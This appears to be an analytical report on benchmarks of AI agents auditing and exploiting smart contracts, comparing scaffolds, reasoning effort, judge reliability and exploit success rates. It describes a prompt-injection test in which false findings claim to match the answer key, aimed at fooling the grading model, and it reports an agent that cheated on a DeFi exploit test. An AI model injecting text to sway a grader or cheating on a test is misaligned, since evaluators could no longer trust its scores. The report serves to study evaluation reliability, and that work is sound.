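A reduced set can rank agents that all ran on it, but scores from it should not appear beside scores from the full benchmark. In the ten-task example, D beats B by 70% to 60% on the full benchmark, but B scores 75% on the reduced set. Listing that 75% beside D's 70% would make B look better.

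Scores on a subset can be higher or lower than scores on the full benchmark. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), one subset chosen with item response theory understated full scores by about six points on average, while another, from the knowledge test MMLU, overstated them by about eight. In adaptive testing, the raw percentage of tasks passed is almost meaningless, because the test steers every agent towards tasks it has a 50% chance of passing.

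*PG-SFT* (2026), a study of agent training, tests agents on 89 of SWE-bench Lite's 300 tasks, chosen partly because they were solved more often and more consistently. It warns that its scores are not directly comparable with those on the public leaderboard.

Anyone can re-score older agents on the reduced set if their task-by-task results are public. If readers need a full-benchmark figure, Ndzomga recommends giving the predicted full score with a confidence interval instead of the raw percentage from the reduced set. The figure should be clearly labeled as a prediction, especially for an agent with a new scaffold or a much stronger model.

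## Re-testing EVMbench: detection rates

EVMbench's developers tested 14 agent configurations, mostly running each model in its maker's scaffold. Between 28 February and 8 March 2026, Peng and colleagues reran the benchmark with 26 configurations to see how much the results depended on scaffold, reasoning effort and model version. They kept the same 120 vulnerabilities from 40 projects, the same containers and the same judge.

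Yajin Zhou, one of the three researchers, co-founded the audit firm BlockSec, according to The Block's *'Replacing humans is not close'* (2026), and Chaoyuan Peng did the work as an intern there. The researchers conclude that agents can't replace human auditors, which suits BlockSec because it sells audits. OpenAI sells the models and would benefit from the opposite conclusion.

The table shows how many of the 120 vulnerabilities each configuration found. A range covers four levels of reasoning effort, and a dash means the re-test did not include the combination.

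| Model | Maker's scaffold | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with custom tools | – | 45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32 | 35 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29–34 | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26–33 | 28–35 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex with multiple agents | 26–31 | – |
| GLM-5 | – | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 20 |

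### Agreement with the original results

Claude Opus 4.6 came first in both evaluations, with 47.5% in the re-test and 45.6% in the original. No whole number of vulnerabilities out of 120 gives 45.6%, so the original figure is probably an average over several runs. Most scores in the re-test come from a single run, and a two-point difference could easily be chance.

The GPT models did much worse in the re-test than in the original test. GPT-5.3-Codex originally scored 39.2%, or about 47 vulnerabilities, according to *Zero Solidity Specialization, #1 on EVMBench*, Dria's announcement of its own result. None of the model's twelve re-test runs found more than 35. GPT-5.2 originally scored 38%, according to Nethermind, but found at most 28.3% in the re-test.

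These gaps of around ten points are larger than any difference between scaffolds in the re-test, and nobody has explained them. One possible cause is that Peng and colleagues sent every request through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to model hosts. They acknowledge that such a service might supply a model that differs from the official one, but Claude Opus 4.6 also ran through OpenRouter and matched its original score. Another possible cause is that the original test used different settings for the GPT models.

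Peng and colleagues emphasise that the rankings are unstable. This was almost inevitable in the middle of the table, where 20 of the 26 configurations found between 25 and 35 vulnerabilities. First place is more secure, as Claude Opus 4.6 leads by 12 vulnerabilities. That lead would be statistically significant on a paired test if there were no more than 30 vulnerabilities, out of 120, that only one of the top two configurations found.

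### Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro

Gemini 3 Pro was the only Google model in the original evaluation. In the re-test it found 20 vulnerabilities and came last, while its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 42 in the same scaffold and came fourth. The difference is 18 percentage points, with a margin of about ±11 even without pairing. Anyone who judged Google's models in general by Gemini 3 Pro's score would have ranked them last at a time when a much better one was becoming available.

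Peng and colleagues say that the original evaluation probably underestimated the Gemini family. But according to their list of release dates, Gemini 3.1 Pro came out on 19 February 2026, the day after EVMbench, so the benchmark's developers could hardly have included it. It would be a mistake to apply one model's score to its whole family or to later versions. Claude models improved almost as much between versions. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 found 37 vulnerabilities and Opus 4.6 found 57, although Opus 4.5 timed out on two projects.

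Some of these successes may come from memory. About 36 of the 40 projects come from contests that ended before August 2025, and OpenZeppelin gives Claude Opus 4.6's knowledge cutoff as May 2025. One task, from a 2024 contest, concerns Coinbase's Smart Wallet, which can have several owners and removes them by their position in a list. Anyone can replay a signed removal instruction on another blockchain, where the same position may hold a different owner. Only Claude Opus 4.6 found this flaw, and its suggested repair matched Coinbase's, which could reflect either good reasoning or memory of the published audit.

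The Sequence project dates from October 2025, after that cutoff. No configuration found either of its two vulnerabilities, and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the code containing one of them as secure. But one project is little evidence, and memory alone can't explain the ranking, since GPT-5.2 has a later cutoff (August 2025) and scored much lower.

### OpenCode against the makers' scaffolds

One of the re-test's main conclusions is that scaffolding "materially affects results". The evidence is six pairs of runs, each with the same model at the same effort level, once in its maker's scaffold (Claude Code or Codex CLI) and once in OpenCode. The last column gives the number of projects completed out of 40, first in the maker's scaffold and then in OpenCode.

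| Model | Maker's scaffold | OpenCode | Difference in points | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 43 | +5.0 | 38, 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32 | 35 | +2.5 | 38, 40 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, low | 33 | 35 | +1.7 | 40, 40 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, medium | 26 | 29 | +2.5 | 40, 40 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, high | 27 | 33 | +5.0 | 40, 40 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, xhigh | 30 | 28 | −1.7 | 40, 40 |

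OpenCode wins five of the six pairs. If the scaffolds were equally good, each pair would be a coin toss, and one scaffold or the other would win at least five of the six about 22% of the time. Four of the pairs use the same model, so the six pairs are not independent tests. Averaging those four leaves one comparison for each of three models. OpenCode wins all three, but one scaffold or the other would do so by chance a quarter of the time.

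A t-test, which accounts for the size of each win and not just the number of wins, gives OpenCode an average advantage of 2.5 points, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 5 (p ≈ 0.06). But the test treats the six pairs as independent, so the true uncertainty is greater.

None of the differences is convincing on its own either. The largest, 5 points for Claude Opus 4.5, has a margin of about ±12 points if the two sets of results are treated as independent samples. A paired test would narrow the margin, but OpenCode's lead of six vulnerabilities could be significant only if it found everything Claude Code found plus six more.

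The timeouts affect the two Claude comparisons in opposite directions. Claude Opus 4.5 lost five projects to timeouts in OpenCode and two in Claude Code, so OpenCode's lead might have been larger without them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost two projects in Claude Code and none in OpenCode. Assuming three vulnerabilities per project and its usual detection rate, it would have found one or two more in Claude Code, roughly halving OpenCode's lead.

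The choice of pairs may also favour OpenCode. Peng and colleagues explain that some other models could not run reliably in it. A buyer would consider that a weakness of OpenCode, but the six pairs don't show it.

The data do support the narrower conclusion that, for these three models, the makers' scaffolds are unlikely to have a large advantage over OpenCode, and OpenCode may be slightly better. Peng and colleagues correctly argue that 5 points is enough to move an agent several places in the ranking. GPT-5.3-Codex at high effort rises from 21st to 11th, but mainly because the scores are so close together. They acknowledge that confirming the pattern would take more models and repeated runs.

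The re-evaluation's text says three models ran in all three scaffolds, but its results show only two scaffolds for each. The Block repeats the error with its example of running Claude on ChatGPT's architecture. No Claude model ran in Codex CLI and no GPT model ran in Claude Code, so the re-test can't show which of those two scaffolds is better.

OpenCode was the only scaffold in the re-test that ran models from several companies, so its column is the closest to a locked-scaffold comparison. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have almost equal detection rates on it, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Claude Opus 4.6 is missing from the column.

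EVMbench's developers do not appear to have replied publicly, and The Block's report includes no comment from them. They might well accept the general point, because their paper says that "tooling and workflow choices materially affect outcomes" and includes one test of GPT-5.2 in OpenCode.

### One model in all three scaffolds

Gao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) later made the missing comparison in *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing*. They ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro in newer versions of the three scaffolds on all 120 vulnerabilities. It found 32 with Claude Code, 34 with Codex and 34 with OpenCode. The test used one fairly weak model and one run per scaffold, but the results give no sign that OpenCode is better than Codex.

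In the same study, extra instructions had a much larger effect. A *skill* is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference material, that an agent can open when needed. Gao and colleagues collected 83 skills for auditing smart contracts and made them available to the agents without telling them to use them. An agent saw only a skill's name and description until it opened the skill.

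With the skills, the number of vulnerabilities GPT-5.5 detected in Codex rose from 79 to 97, a gain of 15 percentage points. In two repetitions it rose from 79 to 95 and from 78 to 100, so the gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5.5 opened skills in all 40 audits. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never opened one in the same scaffold, and its score fell from 34 to 32.

Gao and colleagues conclude that skills consistently improve detection with leading models, but the evidence for the other three models is weak. Claude Opus 4.8 detected two more vulnerabilities but never opened a skill, so the improvement is probably due to chance. GLM-5.1 detected five more but opened skills in only three audits.

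Some of GPT-5.5's gain could also come from leaked answers. Twelve of the skills include collections of past cases, and GPT-5.5 used such material in seven audits. If any of it describes flaws from EVMbench's own public contests, the agent could have looked them up. Even so, specialised instructions that a model uses seem to matter much more on this benchmark than the choice between three general-purpose scaffolds.

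### Reasoning effort

Peng and colleagues also varied the reasoning effort of the two GPT models. The table gives the number of vulnerabilities found.

| Configuration | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Codex CLI | 29 | 31 | 34 | 34 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Codex CLI | 33 | 26 | 27 | 30 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Codex CLI, multiple agents | 28 | 27 | 26 | 31 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenCode | 35 | 29 | 33 | 28 |

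They report that more effort modestly improves results for GPT-5.2 but worsens them for GPT-5.3-Codex, which does better on its low setting than its high one in Codex CLI. But the effect of effort varies across the three GPT-5.3-Codex rows. The highest setting gives the best result with multiple agents and the worst in OpenCode.

All twelve GPT-5.3-Codex scores are between 26 and 35, with a standard deviation of three vulnerabilities. Repeated runs of an identical configuration can vary by nearly that much. GPT-5.5 with skills, for example, scored 97, 95 and 100. GPT-5.5's scores without skills varied less, so effort may have some effect. GPT-5.2's improvement is more orderly, but a gain of five vulnerabilities in single runs is also weak evidence.

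GPT-5.3-Codex did no worse at low effort than at the other settings, which is the more useful result for a buyer because low effort allows the model fewer reasoning tokens. It averaged 32 vulnerabilities at low effort, compared with 27 to 30 at the others. Letting the model use multiple agents brought no visible benefit either. The total across the four effort levels was 112 with multiple agents and 116 without.

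### The reliability of the judge

According to Nethermind, EVMbench's judge, GPT-5, accepts a finding only if it describes the same underlying flaw as the answer key, in the same code path and with the same fix. The judge allows differences in terminology.

To test it, Peng and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite correct audit findings in three ways. The first kind of rewrite changed details but still identified the right vulnerability. The second changed the substance, so it no longer identified that vulnerability. The third was a wrong finding with added text claiming that it matched the answer key, a trick known as *prompt injection*. Three models then judged 120 reports of each kind.

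| Judge | Correct reports accepted | Wrong reports accepted | Wrong reports with injection accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 120 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 120 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 120 | 1 | 1 |

The judges accepted between 0.8% and 2.5% of ordinary wrong reports. All three accepted one particular wrong report, probably because the rewritten finding was still too close to the real vulnerability. The 99.2% accuracy in the paper's summary applies to the two newer judges. GPT-5, the benchmark's standard judge, rejected 97.5% of these reports.

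At an error rate of 2.5%, an agent that misses 90 vulnerabilities would get about two undeserved points out of 120, and Claude Opus 4.6, which missed 63, would get between one and two. Errors this small can't explain the gap between the Gemini versions, but an extra mistake or two could easily produce a two-vulnerability difference between scaffolds.

The test may also be easier than real grading. GPT-5 created the incorrect reports by altering correct ones, whereas a real agent might name the right function but give a partly wrong explanation. Human auditors would need to grade a sample of real agent reports to show how well the judge handles those cases.

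### Recall without precision

Because EVMbench scores only recall, a false report costs the agent nothing. Suppose an agent has a suspicion with probability q of matching a known vulnerability. If a match earns one point and a false report costs c points, reporting it pays on average when

q > c/(1 + c)

If the penalty for a wrong report is a quarter of a point, the agent should report only suspicions with more than a 20% chance of being right. EVMbench sets this penalty, c, to zero, so the best strategy is to report every suspicion, however weak. OpenAI noticed that agents sometimes stop after finding one issue. A scaffold that pushes them to continue would raise their scores even if most of the additional findings were wrong.

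Filtering lowers the detection rate. Nethermind's audit tool removes findings below a confidence threshold, which reduced its recall from 74% to 67%. The filter presumably makes the reports more useful to an auditor, but it removed about eight vulnerabilities that the tool had found on the benchmark.

The same problem affects comparisons between scaffolds. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested agents on 265 changes to C, C++ and Rust projects and found that security-focused scaffolds could raise or lower recall. OpenAI's Codex Security more often declined to report a flaw, while Anthropic's Defending Code scaffold found more flaws at a higher cost. Ranking the scaffolds by recall alone would penalise Codex Security for its caution.

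Gao and colleagues counted the findings in each report on EVMbench. The table gives their results without skills.

| Model and scaffold | Known vulnerabilities found | Findings reported | Share that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 79 | 274 | 28.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 62 | 308 | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, Antigravity | 47 | 170 | 27.6% |
| GLM-5.1, OpenCode | 36 | 298 | 12.1% |
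| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, OpenCode | 34 | 387 | 8.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Codex | 34 | 290 | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Code | 32 | 314 | 10.2% |

Reporting more findings does not make up for a weaker model, since the longest list of findings came from one of the weakest agents. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the same in OpenCode and Codex, although its OpenCode reports contained 97 more findings for an auditor to check. GPT-5.5's first run reported 48 more findings than its third but detected only one more known vulnerability.

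A finding that doesn't match EVMbench's selective answer key may still be correct, so the last column doesn't truly measure precision. Measuring precision properly would require a complete list of the real flaws in each project, or experts to check the unmatched findings.

### Later detection scores

Newer systems soon passed the 47.5% that Peng and colleagues described as a detection ceiling. Dria's security agent, Kai, found 64.2% of the vulnerabilities, and Nethermind's tool found 67%, though each company was reporting on its own specialised product. GPT-5.5 then found 65.8% in Codex without any audit skills, so a general-purpose agent roughly matched them. With the skills, it averaged 81% over three runs.

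The order of the model families also changed. Claude Opus 4.6 was far ahead of every GPT model in March, but GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.8 by 14 points, with a margin of error of about ±12 points before pairing. GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.3-Codex is harder to measure, because it is at least 38 points against the re-test's scores for GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex CLI but 27 against the original score that Dria reports.

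Some of the improvement may come from contamination, because the audits were already public and EVMbench itself came out two months before GPT-5.5.

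## Re-testing EVMbench: exploit rates

Between February and June 2026, three teams reported best exploit rates of 72%, 61%, 0% and 44% for AI agents attacking smart contracts. Only the 72% and 61% figures cover the same tasks, and the 44% figure isn't a success rate.

| Best result | Reported | Agent | Tasks | What the percentage counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72.2% | February | GPT-5.3-Codex | EVMbench's 16 exploit tasks | Points out of 24, with partial credit |
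| 61.1% | March | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The same 16 tasks | Points out of 24, with partial credit |
| 0% | March | Five agents | 22 real attacks | Attempts that made a profit |
| 43.7% | June | GPT-5.5 in Codex | 200 real attacks | Average share of the original attacker's profit |

Yajin Zhou, one of the re-test's researchers, compared the 72% with the 0% in a post quoted by The Block. This comparison leaves out his own team's 61%, the only figure directly comparable with the original. The team got 61% on the same tasks as the original 72%, and 0% on a new set of tasks under new rules.

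### Scores on the original tasks

Peng and colleagues ran 15 agent configurations on the exploit tasks, most of them only once. The labels in brackets are levels of reasoning effort.

| Configuration | Points out of 24 | Score | Tasks fully passed, of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14.67 | 61.1% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.00 | 58.3% | 8 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (medium) | 11.93 | 49.7% | 8 |
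| GPT-5.3-Codex (xhigh) | 11.00 | 45.8% | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11.00 | 45.8% | 5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (low) | 10.00 | 41.7% | 6 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (high) | 9.94 | 41.4% | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 (low) | 9.00 | 37.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.67 | 36.1% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.67 | 32.0% | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | 7.00 | 29.2% | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.00 | 29.2% | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 (high) | 5.67 | 23.6% | 3 |
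| Gemini 3.1 Pro with custom tools | 5.00 | 20.8% | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 (medium) | 4.00 | 16.7% | 3 |

Each vulnerability counts for 4.2 percentage points, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by less than one vulnerability. Because Claude Opus 4.6 was far ahead in detection, Peng and colleagues suggest that exploitation may require different abilities, but Sonnet's lead is too small to support this.

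The rest of the table gives their idea a little more support. Across these 15 configurations, the rank correlation between detection and exploit scores is about −0.2, which is practically none. Gemini 3 Pro came last in detection but ties for fourth place in exploitation, ahead of its successor. Peng and colleagues conclude that auditors should use different models for different stages of their work. But most of the detection scores were close together, and single runs on 24 vulnerabilities are noisy enough to change the order of similar agents. Three of the tasks were not fully passed by any agent, so only the other 13 helped to separate the agents by that measure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 9 of 16 tasks, which gives a 95% interval of 33% to 77% if the tasks are a sample from a larger pool.

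### Lower scores for the GPT models

GPT-5.3-Codex originally earned 17.33 points, but its best run in the re-test earned 11.93. GPT-5.2 fell by at least as much, from 15 points in an experiment by EVMbench's developers to no more than 9 in the re-test.

The choice of tasks can't explain the gap, because the tasks were the same. Luck within a single run could explain some of it. If GPT-5.3-Codex had an independent 50% chance on each of the 24 vulnerabilities, which is the noisiest case, its total would have a standard deviation of √(24 × 0.25), or 2.4 points. Its four re-test runs average 10.7 points, and a gap of at least 6.6 points between one run and the average of four others would occur about 2% of the time. The real noise is probably smaller, since all four runs were within two points of each other.

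Reasoning effort doesn't explain the gap either, unless the original run used a setting other than the four Peng and colleagues tried. Access through OpenRouter is a more plausible explanation, and could also explain these models' lower detection scores. Peng and colleagues cite research that found performance differences of up to 47% between third-party services and the official models, though they have no evidence of a problem with OpenRouter itself.

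Claude Opus 4.6's detection score held up through OpenRouter, so any fault may lie in the connection between Codex CLI and OpenRouter. Running the GPT models through OpenAI's own service would test this. Until someone does, the change of leader from GPT-5.3-Codex to Claude Sonnet 4.6 is weak evidence of which model is better at exploiting contracts.

### Reasoning effort and GPT-5.2

GPT-5.2 scored 37.5% at low effort, 16.7% at medium, 23.6% at high and 29.2% at the highest setting. Peng and colleagues say that more effort made the model worse, and suggest that it may overthink simple exploits.

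But GPT-5.2's score rises with each increase in effort above medium, so only the low-effort run fits that description. GPT-5.3-Codex did best at medium effort, where GPT-5.2 did worst. In detection, GPT-5.2 improved slightly with more effort.

Chance is a simpler explanation. GPT-5.2's best and worst runs differ by five points out of 24. If effort had no effect, and each vulnerability had the same 27% chance of success in every run, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about three points. A five-point difference is unsurprising when it is the largest of the six gaps between four runs.

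### Hints about the vulnerability

Peng and colleagues report the EVMbench paper's results from a hint experiment, in which the benchmark's developers gave GPT-5.2 increasing amounts of information about the vulnerabilities.

| Information given to GPT-5.2 | Exploit score | Points out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 15 |
| Which mechanism is broken | 76.4% | 18⅓ |
| The same, plus hints at the level of the grading | 95.8% | 23 |

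Peng and colleagues take this result as support for pairing agents with human auditors, since the agent makes good use of what people tell it, but that seems to overstate what the experiment shows. The hints came from people who already knew the answer, and an auditor who can say which mechanism is broken has already done much of the audit. The experiment is closer to a case where someone has found a flaw and wants an agent to demonstrate that it is real.

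### The 22 real attacks

To avoid material that models may have seen in training, Peng and colleagues collected attacks from after mid-February 2026, when the models they tested were already released or about to be. They drew on ClaraHacks, a public collection of incidents, and on BlockSec's archive.

An incident qualified if the attack had caused a confirmed loss on a public blockchain and depended on a single serious logic flaw. The contract's source code also had to be public or recoverable, and the attack had to be reproducible in isolation. Real attackers had therefore exploited every included flaw, which avoids one problem with EVMbench, where OpenZeppelin disputed whether some of the listed flaws were exploitable.

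Five agents attempted each incident: Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, GPT-5.3-Codex at high effort in Codex CLI, and GLM-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenCode. Each agent received a copy of the blockchain from one block before the real attack. It could query the chain's state and run test programs against the copy. An attempt succeeded if replaying the agent's transactions left the attacker with a net profit.

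None of the 110 attempts succeeded within the six-hour limit. According to Peng and colleagues, agents spent most of their time reading code and querying the chain without settling on a strategy. Some gave up after repeated failed transactions, and others could not assemble all the steps of an attack. Peng and colleagues don't report how often each happened.

### How low the true rate could be

An agent that succeeded on none of the 22 incidents could still succeed on others. An agent with a true success rate of r would fail on all 22 with probability (1 − r)²². Setting this to 5% gives r = 12.7%, the upper 95% bound for each agent. An agent that could profit from one real attack in ten would have about a 10% chance of failing on all 22.

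Treating all 110 attempts as independent would lower the bound to 2.7%, but five agents that attempt the same incident are likely to fail for the same reasons. Correcting for grouped tasks gives an effective sample size of 110/(1 + 4ρ), where ρ is the correlation between agents on the same incident. With ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size is about 37 attempts and the bound is 8%. ρ can't be estimated from these data because no attempt succeeded. The pooled bound also applies only to the average of the five agents, and the best agent's exploit rate could be higher.

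The difference from the EVMbench tasks is too large to be chance, at least for the stronger agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fully passed 9 of the 16 EVMbench tasks but none of the 22 tasks here. If its true pass rate were the same on both sets, a split this uneven would happen less than once in 10,000 times.

### Why contamination is not enough

Since the incidents were chosen to rule out memorised answers, it is tempting to read the drop to 0% as the part of the EVMbench score that came from memory. Peng and colleagues are more careful and attribute some of it to their stricter conditions. Several things changed at once:

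- The tasks were new.
- The agents faced a copy of a real blockchain, with real balances and connections to other contracts. EVMbench uses a clean local chain, sometimes with mock contracts, according to OpenAI.
- The agents had to obtain the tokens they needed for the attack.
- They had to make a net profit, and draining part of the funds earned no partial credit.
- They had six hours and no hints.

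The lack of hints probably matters less than the others, because GPT-5.2 also had none when it scored 62.5% on EVMbench.

The detection results on the same incidents are evidence against a large role for memory. Seven of the eight agents had a higher detection rate on the incidents than on EVMbench. GPT-5.3-Codex at high effort scored at most 27.5% on EVMbench and 59.1% on the incidents, and GLM-5 scored 20.8% and 42.9%. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro with custom tools did worse on the incidents. They may be easier to diagnose because each has one flaw, but agents that depended heavily on memory should have struggled with detection too.

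SCONE-bench, which also uses real attacks on copies of real blockchains, provides better evidence. In December 2025, Xiao and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of 20 contracts attacked after its knowledge cutoff. The agent wasn't told what the flaw was, had only 60 minutes, and had to gain at least 0.1 units of the chain's own currency. Claude Opus 4.5 is older than Claude Opus 4.6, which failed on all 22 of the later incidents.

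SCONE-bench was more lenient in other ways. It counted the best of eight attempts and started the agent with a million units of the chain's currency, the contract's code and useful data about its balances. If all 20 contracts were equally hard, a 65% success rate over eight attempts would mean only 12% per attempt, and an agent with that rate would fail on all 22 incidents about 6% of the time. Some contracts are surely harder than others, which makes the true single-attempt rate higher than 12%, so the extra attempts probably don't explain the whole difference.

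The same team also ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 once each on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. Both agents found and exploited two new flaws, together worth $3,694 in simulation. Running GPT-5 cost $3,476, so the profit was small. Still, this shows that agents could complete profitable attacks on real contracts without help or prior knowledge of the flaws, months before the re-test found that none did.

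### CyberChainBench's 43.7%

CyberChainBench, which draws on a public collection of past attacks, ran its exploit test on 200 of its 541 cases. For each case, Huang and colleagues divided the agent's profit by the original attacker's profit and capped the result at 1, then averaged over all cases. An agent could therefore score 50% by taking half the attacker's profit in every case, or by taking all of it in half the cases and nothing in the rest.

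This test gave agents considerable help. It identified the vulnerable function and the type of flaw, and it provided a tool that ran their exploit on a copy of the chain and returned the profit. Agents could use the tool repeatedly for 30 minutes, and their best attempt counted.

| Agent | Detection score | Exploit score | Total profit | Cost per exploit case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 37.5% | 43.7% | $57.4M | $2.39 |
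| GPT-5.4, Codex | 32.5% | 43.3% | $25.3M | $3.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 33.8% | 42.3% | $45.5M | $4.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 30.9% | 37.4% | $24.2M | $3.51 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, OpenCode | 22.6% | 36.6% | $44.7M | $0.37 |
| GLM-5.1, OpenCode | 16.8% | 24.9% | $35.0M | $0.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 37.2% | 20.2% | $10.7M | $14.92 |
| GPT-5.2, Codex | 17.7% | 17.5% | $9.2M | $0.34 |
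| MiniMax-M2.7, OpenCode | 4.6% | 12.0% | $7.8M | $0.54 |
| Kimi-K2.6, OpenCode | 6.5% | 3.6% | $0.2M | $0.11 |

The top two agents have nearly the same exploit score, but GPT-5.5 took more than twice as much money as the other. GLM-5.1 also took more than GPT-5.4, despite a much lower score. Dollar totals depend on a few very large attacks. In SCONE-bench's recent cases, two contracts accounted for 92% of the value, so ranking agents by money mostly reflects how they did on those two.

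Claude Opus 4.6 ran in Claude Code both here and in Peng and colleagues' test on the 22 incidents, so the results can be roughly compared. Its average score here was 37.4%, and each case counts for at most 1, so it made some profit on at least 37.4% of cases. Peng and colleagues counted any net profit as a success. At a 37.4% success rate, the chance of failing on all 22 incidents would be about 1 in 30,000.

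Harder incidents don't easily explain this result. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 13.0% on the cases that CyberChainBench rates as hard. Even if all 22 incidents were that hard, it would have had only about a 5% chance of failing on all of them. Six of the 22 were simple enough that all or nearly all agents detected the flaw.

The age of the attacks made little difference to exploit scores on CyberChainBench, which fell by only 2 to 6 points for attacks from 2025 onwards. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, went from 44.9% to 38.8%.

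The help that agents received is a more likely cause. *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, from a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of a venture capital firm, describes a test on 20 real price-manipulation attacks. The agent knew the type of flaw but not the details. It produced a profitable exploit in 10 cases on the first run, but the researchers found that it had cheated. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reports a baseline success rate of 10% and identifies the agent as GPT-5.4 in Codex, which scored 43.3% on CyberChainBench.

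Two successes in 20 is compatible with a true rate of 3% to 30%, so this result is consistent with Peng and colleagues' result of zero. When the a16z crypto team gave the agent structured knowledge from real attacks, the rate rose to 70%. That figure would be inflated if the knowledge came from the same 20 attacks.

Refusals or a fault in the test could also explain the failures. Huang and colleagues ran their main tests with safety filters disabled where possible, while Peng and colleagues used OpenRouter and don't report whether any agent refused. Peng and colleagues also don't report running the original attacks through the grader, the usual way to check that a known solution passes. They required every attack to be reproducible, which makes a fault less likely, but when every agent fails on every task, including the simple ones, a known success would help confirm that the test works.

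### Finding flaws or exploiting them

EVMbench's developers concluded that "discovery, not repair or transaction construction, is the primary bottleneck". Peng and colleagues say that their incidents directly contradict this.

The original argument rests partly on agents scoring higher in exploitation than in detection. But an unaided agent has to find a flaw before it can exploit it, so a higher exploit rate can't mean that exploiting a flaw is easier than finding one. Either the flaws chosen for the exploit tasks were easier to find, or something about those tasks made agents better at finding them. OpenAI suggests the second explanation, since in exploit mode the goal is explicit and the agent can keep trying until the funds are gone, whereas in detection it sometimes stops after one finding.

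The evidence that agents are limited by their ability to find flaws is stronger for repairs than for exploits. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.2 fixed 90.2% of flaws when told which mechanism was broken, while the best unaided agent fixed 41.5%.

For exploits, however, the hint experiment suggests that finding the flaw was not the main obstacle. Without hints, GPT-5.2 missed nine of the 24 points. Hints about which mechanism was broken recovered 3⅓ of them, and the grading-level hints recovered another 4⅔. If finding the flaw had been the main obstacle, the first hints should have recovered most of the nine. This isn't conclusive, because an agent told which mechanism is broken may still have to find part of the flaw.

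Peng and colleagues' comparison has the advantage of using the same incidents for detection and exploitation. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 graded incidents and exploited none. This shows that exploitation was harder under those conditions, but it isn't strong evidence that exploitation is harder in general, because we don't know why every exploit attempt failed.

CyberChainBench suggests that the relative difficulty of detection and exploitation varies by model. Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost the best at detection, yet it earned only a fifth of the available profit when told where the flaw was. DeepSeek V4 Pro was much weaker at detection but did nearly as well as Claude Opus 4.6 at exploitation. The two scores use different rules and different numbers of cases, so they can't be subtracted from each other. But even the best agent missed more than half of the profit when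 the flaw was already identified, so exploitation was a serious obstacle in itself.

Turning a known flaw into a working exploit is harder in conventional software than in smart contracts. ExploitGym covers 898 flaws in open-source programs, the V8 engine and the Linux kernel, and gives the agent a description of each flaw and an input that triggers it. Cheng and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 produced working exploits for 15 of these flaws and Claude Mythos Preview for 157, even with some security defences switched off. Smart contracts are probably easier to exploit because they lack the memory protections that an attacker must get past in a browser or an operating system.

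The strongest models may now have little trouble with either step on contracts like those in SCONE-bench. Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts from attacks reported after 1 January 2026, taking $35 million in simulation, about $15 million more than the next model. Anthropic ran this test on its own model and counted the best of eight attempts. With only 12 contracts, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 76% to 100%. Even the lower end is far above 12.7%, the highest rate consistent with Peng and colleagues' result for any of their five agents, although the two tests took place less than three months apart.

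## Designing and reporting a fair comparison

An evaluator might want to know which of two models is better, how well one model can do at its best, or how much of a gap in scores comes from the scaffold. Each question needs its own experiment. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* shows that the choice of question affects how reliable a ranking is. On a scale from 0 to 1, rankings of complete agents (fixed pairs of model and scaffold) had reliabilities between 0.94 and 0.99 across HAL's nine benchmarks. Rankings of the models alone, from the same results, had reliabilities between 0.15 and 0.84.

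### Three designs and their costs

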